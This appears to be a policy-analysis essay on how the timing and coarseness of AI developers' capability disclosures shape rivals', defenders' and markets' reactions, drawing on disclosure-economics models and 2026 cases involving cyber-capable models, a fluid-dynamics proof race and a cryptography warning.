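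Investors can interpret a later disclosure more favourably than an earlier one. *Not Only What but Also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2014) shows this in a model where a manager may learn several pieces of information over two periods and wants a high share price in both. The result holds even though the time at which the manager learns something is unrelated to the firm's value. In AI, timing does depend partly on strength, because faster developers cross thresholds sooner. The two effects oppose each other, so a late announcement is weaker evidence of slow progress than a rival might assume.

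### What silence conveys between announcements

A rival also learns from the time that passes without an announcement. Suppose it thinks a developer is equally likely to be fast, averaging 4 months between thresholds, or slow, averaging 12, and that waits are memoryless (the time already waited doesn't affect the time remaining). An announcement after exactly 6 months raises the probability that the developer is fast from 50% to only 52%. Six months without an announcement lowers it from 50% to 27%, and a year without one lowers it to 12%.

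Silence is less informative if the developer might be hiding a result. If the rival thinks the developer keeps half of its threshold crossings secret, six months of silence lowers the probability only to 38%.

The law can make silence more informative. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) presents a model in which firms risk lawsuits if they fail to disclose bad news. That risk leads them to publish less good news, and silence becomes a favourable sign. If a developer faced a heavy penalty for concealing that its AI had crossed a danger threshold, a rival could take the developer's silence as evidence that the AI had not crossed it.

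*Beeps* (Ely, 2017) shows how a sender can delay announcements so that silence stays reassuring. In its example, an office worker stops working to check her email once she is sure enough that a message has arrived. Someone who wants her to keep working controls the beep that announces new messages.

In an AI version, a developer makes breakthroughs at random times, on average one every 12 months. Its rival speeds up once it is more than 50% sure that the developer has made one, and the developer wants to delay the rival speeding up as long as possible. The table applies Ely's formulas to this case.

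| Announcement rule | Average time until the rival speeds up |
|---|---|
| Never announce | 8.3 months |
| Announce every breakthrough at once | 12 months |
| Announce each breakthrough at once with 80% probability | 14.1 months |
| Announce every breakthrough 8.3 months late | 20.3 months |

If the developer never announces anything, the rival's estimate of the probability that a breakthrough has occurred rises to 50% after 8.3 months. If the developer announces breakthroughs immediately, the rival can infer from silence that there has been none, but it reacts as soon as one occurs. With an 8.3-month delay, a rival that has heard nothing knows only that there had been no breakthrough 8.3 months ago. The probability that one has occurred since then never exceeds 50%, so the rival doesn't speed up.

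This works only if the rival trusts the developer to follow the rule. Once the 8.3 months are over, the developer would rather stay silent longer. A rival that expected this would learn nothing from silence and would speed up after 8.3 months, as if the developer never announced anything. *Persuading the Principal to Wait* studies a similar problem, in which an agent's information affects when someone else takes an irreversible step, and finds that being able to control the information can hurt the agent. Some gradual policies work without commitment, according to *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024).

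Ely's best rule would also be a bad way to warn people. Defenders would hear about every dangerous capability more than eight months late.

### Schedules, batching and delay

A developer can hide its pace by announcing on fixed dates or after a delay, but either method gives defenders less warning. The table compares four announcement rules for a developer whose announcements come six months apart. It assumes that threshold crossings are equally likely at any time in a quarter, and that the rival knows the rule but nothing else about the developer's pace.

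| Reporting rule | Average warning time lost | 95% range for the true interval |
|---|---|---|
| At once | None | Exactly 6 months |
| Always three months late | 3 months | Exactly 6 months |
| On the last day of each quarter | 1.5 months | 3.7–8.3 months |
| After a random delay of up to six months | 3 months | 1.3–10.7 months |

A constant delay is the worst of these for hiding pace, because defenders hear of each advance three months late and the interval between announcements still matches the interval between advances. It does hide the developer's latest progress. Announcing only on quarterly dates blurs the interval as much as a random delay of up to three months would, and outsiders can check that the developer has kept to the dates, whereas a developer using a random delay could secretly choose its length to suit itself.

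None of these rules hides a developer's long-run pace. If it makes seven announcements over three years, each rounded to a quarterly date, the rounding changes the length of the whole period by less than three months. The rival therefore knows the true average interval to within half a month.

OpenAI's dates show how little a reporting schedule might achieve. If the company had reported only at the end of each quarter, it would have announced possible High capability on March 31 and possible Critical capability on September 30. Both warnings would have come 54 days later, and the gap between them would still have been 183 days. The rival would have been less sure of the true interval, which could have been from three to nine months. It also wouldn't have learned that OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a confirmed designation.

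Such a schedule would have been hard to keep. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, almost four weeks before the end of the quarter, so it would have had to either delay the model or release it without announcing that it was Critical.

Batching hides more when it covers several results. If a developer crosses thresholds in three fields in January, March and June and reports them together on June 30, a rival learns of three crossings in half a year but can't tell which came first or whether the gaps between them were shrinking. However, defenders hear about the January result five months late. Companies could also agree on a shared reporting date, so that if two of them crossed the same threshold in the same quarter, their announcements wouldn't reveal which crossed it first.

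A developer can instead publish a finding without saying when it made the discovery, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their December statement on cryptography. Readers still know that the discovery was made no later than the publication date.

The harm from delay depends on how long defenders have before others gain the same capability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, describes a "defender's window", a period in which defenders can use advanced AI to strengthen their systems before strong hacking tools become widely available. If that window lasts six months, quarterly reporting uses up a quarter of it on average, and a three-month delay uses up half. OpenAI's August warning came 27 days before it released Astra, so a one-month delay would have left the public with no notice.

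A developer can avoid some of this drawback by warning the people who need to act before it tells everyone else. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. In Ding's model, a confidential channel reduces accident risk much more than public warnings alone. If too many people have to act for the news to stay secret, the developer has little to gain by delaying the public announcement. It could still wait for a scheduled report to announce less urgent results, such as a threshold crossing in automated research that gives outsiders nothing to patch.

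## Partial disclosures in practice and how others responded

Three times in 2026, rivals, governments or investors had to react to an AI result after hearing only part of it. In April and December, developers gave details to people who could act on them and told the public much less. In September, a rival heard a rumour of a result before the researchers had published anything. The timing suggests that the news changed what others did, but some may have been carrying out existing plans.

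### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, after using it internally for six weeks. By then, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

Anthropic gave software maintainers details of the flaws in their software. It gave the model itself to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered them up to $100 million of free use. It also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials.

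Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks. The 11 included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI models. Unless the terms of access prevented it, some of Anthropic's rivals could test Mythos Preview instead of guessing its capability level from the announcement. OpenAI was not on the list. In Ding's model, a confidential channel reduces accident risk because the rival never hears the warning, but here some of the best-placed defenders were also rivals.

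The public heard a coarse claim about the level reached, which was that AI could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic supported the claim with three examples that maintainers had already fixed:

- A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash any machine just by connecting to it.
- A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without noticing the problem.
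- Several flaws in Linux, used together, let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

Anthropic also published benchmark scores and the model's price, $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. The price gives rivals a hint of what the model costs to run. Anthropic withheld the model from general release and kept back the details of unpatched flaws, although it published hash commitments for some of them.

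Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that governments and organisations around the world raised alarms about the model, so many listeners seem to have believed the claim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the "fear-based marketing" remark on the Core Memory podcast. He had a commercial reason to play down a competitor's model, so the remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI believed. OpenAI's actions are better evidence, but they are also hard to interpret.

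### Was OpenAI's next release a response?

On April 14, a week after the Mythos Preview announcement, OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives verified defenders models with fewer restrictions. It opened the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered those in the highest tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests and can analyse programs without their source code. The same day, the software developer Willison (2026) called this model "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos".

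The timing supports that description, but OpenAI gave a different explanation. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) presents the expansion as the next step in a programme OpenAI had launched in February and as preparation for its own coming models. It doesn't mention Anthropic, but its statement that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" reads like a criticism of Anthropic for hand-picking its partners. OpenAI could have added that sentence in a day, but training and testing a specialised model in a week would have been much harder.

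News reports also show that OpenAI had similar plans before April 14. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 9 that OpenAI was finalising a product with advanced cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of partners. The next day, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI was reportedly preparing a model, known internally as "Spud", that could match Mythos in cybersecurity.

Such reports affect how strongly an announcement suggests a response. Suppose an observer thinks there is an even chance that OpenAI will respond to Mythos Preview, and that any response will come within a week. If OpenAI makes a major cybersecurity announcement every six weeks on average, at random times, it has a 15% chance of making one that week anyway. After seeing an announcement, the observer should raise the estimated probability of a response from 50% to 87%. But if the product was nearly finished, so that the chance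 of a launch that week was already 60%, the estimate should rise only to about 63%.

Even if OpenAI responded, it may not have sped up its research. The April 14 announcement mostly widened access to a modified version of an existing model. Ding concludes that public records can't establish whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. They also can't distinguish a reaction to the warning from one to the benchmark results Anthropic published with it.

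Later events are even harder to trace back to April. By June 25, Anthropic had revoked access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a directive from the US Commerce Department. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials wanted OpenAI to restrict its next model too. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic revoked access, so the government may not have been extending its response from one company to the other. Altman told employees that a limited release was not OpenAI's "preferred long term model".

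The two companies' arrangements for defenders have since become more alike. In August, OpenAI created a second tier in its Daybreak programme, giving some partners a more advanced model (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). It followed this in November with a new specialised model, which it described in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. In October, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access and moved the Glasswing members into one of them.

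A footnote to Anthropic's April 7 announcement promised a programme for verifying security professionals, a week before OpenAI expanded its own. Anthropic's tiers came after OpenAI's and may have borrowed details from them, but Anthropic didn't need OpenAI's example to have the idea.

### The Navier–Stokes rumour

The outside mathematicians in this case were Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. On August 15, they proved that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Scientific American reports that they checked the proof by computer but then had to make sense of it, because the explanation their AI models had written was barely readable. They had not solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks the same question about fluids with viscosity.

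The pair had not published their method, and OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its AI agents saw any of their work before the pair published it. But the pair had used several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says it accessed no specific user data to solve the problem, but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats this as a question of trust, because researchers need to know whether they can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

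The public had heard nothing official when the rumour reached OpenAI on September 1. The rumour included no method and didn't indicate whether to look for a proof that fluids always flow smoothly or for an example in which they blow up, so OpenAI had to assign separate groups of agents to each possibility.

OpenAI started by spreading its agents across all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. It also gave them some easier questions, including a version of the Euler problem with no outside force on the fluid, which nearly 100 agents solved in about 50 hours. After that, OpenAI decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. The group that found the solution had around 10,000 agents running at once. Work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of the 300 billion tokens that the agents wrote.

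The rumour helps explain when OpenAI started, and OpenAI's own Euler result explains why it concentrated on this problem. Of the three cases, this one has the best evidence of a response, because OpenAI named the rumour as a cause and gave a date. Ding says the effort started within days of the rumours, but OpenAI dates both the rumours and the start of the effort to September 1.

That account leaves two matters in dispute. One is whether the rumour started OpenAI's work on the problem or enlarged it. Buckmaster says OpenAI apparently already had a team on it. OpenAI had also been training its new model since August 28 and had seen its mathematical ability jump, so it might soon have tried famous problems anyway. The rumour may have saved it only days or weeks, but a few days could decide who published first, since Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's announcement came 12 hours after Buckmaster's.

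The other dispute is whether anything more than feasibility leaked. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the company had used the pair's prompts or proofs. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution to the Euler problem was completely different from theirs, but that its Navier–Stokes solution followed a similar method. The similarity could suggest a leak, but it could also easily have arisen because both teams relied heavily on a strategy that two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had already published.

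The rumour also led OpenAI to overestimate the pair's achievement, so it offered to recognise their priority on Navier–Stokes in a joint announcement. If the pair had announced in August exactly what they had proved, the news would have been less dramatic, but OpenAI would also have had their method to build on, so a precise announcement might not have slowed it down.

### The December cryptography warning

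In the months before December, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in cryptography used on the internet, according to the joint statement Anthropic published on December 5. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The National Security Agency (NSA) then briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on the weaknesses, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said his company had also received a briefing.

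The public learned about the discoveries in stages, just after news of a different discovery had come out. The table shows the main announcements. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

| Date | Who spoke | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic | Unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards |
| December 2 | NSA | AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, so national security systems should move to post-quantum cryptography faster |
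| December 2 | NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office | There was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| December 2 | Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple | Organisations should adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible |
| December 3 | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | The discovery was new and valid but not an immediate threat |
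| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their researchers had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models |

In the December 5 statement, the companies wrote that the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards set by NIST, the American standards institute, and "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The first assurance doesn't cover Anthropic's November 30 research, which concerns post-quantum algorithms and which the companies described as unrelated. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reports that this research found theoretical weaknesses in two of the algorithms, though not enough to stop using them.

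The second assurance doesn't rule out a later threat. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they can. If a message has to stay secret for ten years, an attack that becomes practical in five would expose it. The agencies could therefore advise people to hurry, without contradicting themselves, while telling them that nobody was about to empty their bank accounts.

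The companies wrote that they are "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines", but they did give a rough date, "in recent months". A rival that wants to measure their pace therefore gets a band several months wide instead of a day. Johnson notes that neither the companies nor the government identified the affected algorithms or said whether the weaknesses break them or only weaken them somewhat. The statement also leaves open whether the two companies found the same weaknesses.

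Rivals still learn a good deal from the statement: AI models can find such weaknesses, and this one lies in the underlying mathematics, not in faulty software, and does not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Suppose a rival had thought that ten algorithms were equally likely to be affected, four of them post-quantum standards. Ruling out those four would give it 0.74 bits of information. The government could hardly have hidden that these standards are unaffected, because telling everyone to move to them implies that they are safer.

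Both companies also said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. This makes the warning more credible, since a company would be unlikely to rush such a large job for publicity. It also suggests how soon they think the protection might matter.

### How people filled the gaps

Experts began working out the missing details within a day. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects several of their reactions. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reasoned that a new quantum algorithm would be a serious threat only if quantum computers had also improved greatly, which nobody had reported, so he inferred that the attack must run on ordinary computers. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, a very common form of cryptography, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought,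 but that RSA, an older method, might be safe enough for now.

Prince told people to assume the warning covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. His advice differs from Valsorda's on RSA, and neither the companies nor the government has confirmed either view. Prince had received a briefing, so a rival might give his words more weight, although he may only have been recommending caution. When many people receive private details, a rival can study each person's public remarks as well as the official statement.

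Other readers went much further, with Johnson describing speculation that banks and large parts of the internet were only days or weeks from being vulnerable. People also confused the two discoveries. Some were already nervous because of rumours the week before that AI was close to solving P versus NP, the problem of whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. A solution could have serious consequences for encryption.

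Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply while cybersecurity shares rose, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). On December 3, hours after the government's warning, the owners of four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year moved 50 bitcoins each to newer and more secure kinds of address. Nobody has established why they did it.

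The labs and the government then coordinated their December 5 statements to calm people. Caputo and colleagues describe this as an attempt to avoid repeating the earlier confusion. A coarse report does less damage when it states clearly which possibilities it rules out. The companies could have published the same general assurances on December 2 without revealing any more about the weaknesses, and this might have prevented some of the alarm.

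Some of what looks like a response to the warning had begun earlier. On October 1, NSA announced measures to move national security systems to post-quantum cryptography, following an executive order. Otto (2026) explains in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency's December notice also came shortly before a January 1 deadline in its existing rules. An agency that replaces its encryption this month may just be meeting that deadline. Anthropic and OpenAI provide the clearest evidence of a change, because they described their old timetable as well as their new one. But they knew about the weaknesses before the public did, so they were responding to the discoveries rather than the announcement.

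There is no public evidence yet of how rival developers or foreign intelligence services responded. A service that started its own search for the weaknesses would have strong reason to hide it. The companies cited possible foreign discoveries as a reason not to slow legitimate research, pointing out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

### What data would identify a response

To show that a rival sped up because of a warning, a researcher needs to know what the rival would have done without it. Ding recommends comparing the dates of the rival's actions with the computing and release schedules it had before the warning. Researchers should also count the rival's work on more capable models separately from any wider access it gives defenders, because only the first is pursuit.

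Suppose that on April 6 OpenAI planned to launch GPT-5.4-Cyber on May 12. The actual launch on April 14 would then have been four weeks early. If its products unrelated to security launched a week late on average that spring, the best estimate is that something made this one launch five weeks sooner. That could still be chance, and a single early launch is only suggestive if launches typically miss their planned dates by about three weeks in either direction. If OpenAI was already planning on April 6 to launch on April 14, Mythos Preview didn't change the date.

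Researchers also need to know when the rival heard the news. If a Glasswing partner that develops AI had sped up its own research in March after trying Mythos Preview, researchers who looked for responses only from April 7 onward would mistake this for an existing plan. Private briefings make responses harder to detect, and records of who was briefed and when would be as useful as the schedules.

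The table suggests which records would help most with four of the possible responses.

| Possible response | Records that would help |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4-Cyber | The planned launch date before April 7, and the date when training of this version began |
| OpenAI's mathematics effort | Logs of any earlier work on the same problems, and the original testing plan for the new model |
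| Faster moves to post-quantum cryptography | Migration schedules from November, especially from organisations without a January deadline |
| The fall in Bitcoin | Prices minute by minute around each announcement, compared with currencies that already use post-quantum signatures |

The comparison in the last row would work because Bitcoin relies on elliptic curves, so currencies with post-quantum signatures should have fallen less if the December 2 notice caused the fall. If they fell just as much, investors may have been selling cryptocurrencies for some other reason, or may not have distinguished between the two kinds.

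A change in the law could provide better evidence than any single case. Ding's model predicts more pursuit after compulsory warnings than after voluntary ones, and researchers could test this by comparing how rivals behave before and after a government makes reporting compulsory. Ding warns that such a rule might also change which tests developers run, which would make the comparison less reliable. Ding suggests that an oversight body or outside evaluator hold confidential records of every required test and compare them with the published warnings to see which findings developers keep quiet.

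The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could hold dated copies of release schedules in the same way. Developers would object to publishing the schedules because this would reveal their pace. An evaluator could instead report only whether a developer had moved a launch by more than two weeks following a rival's announcement.
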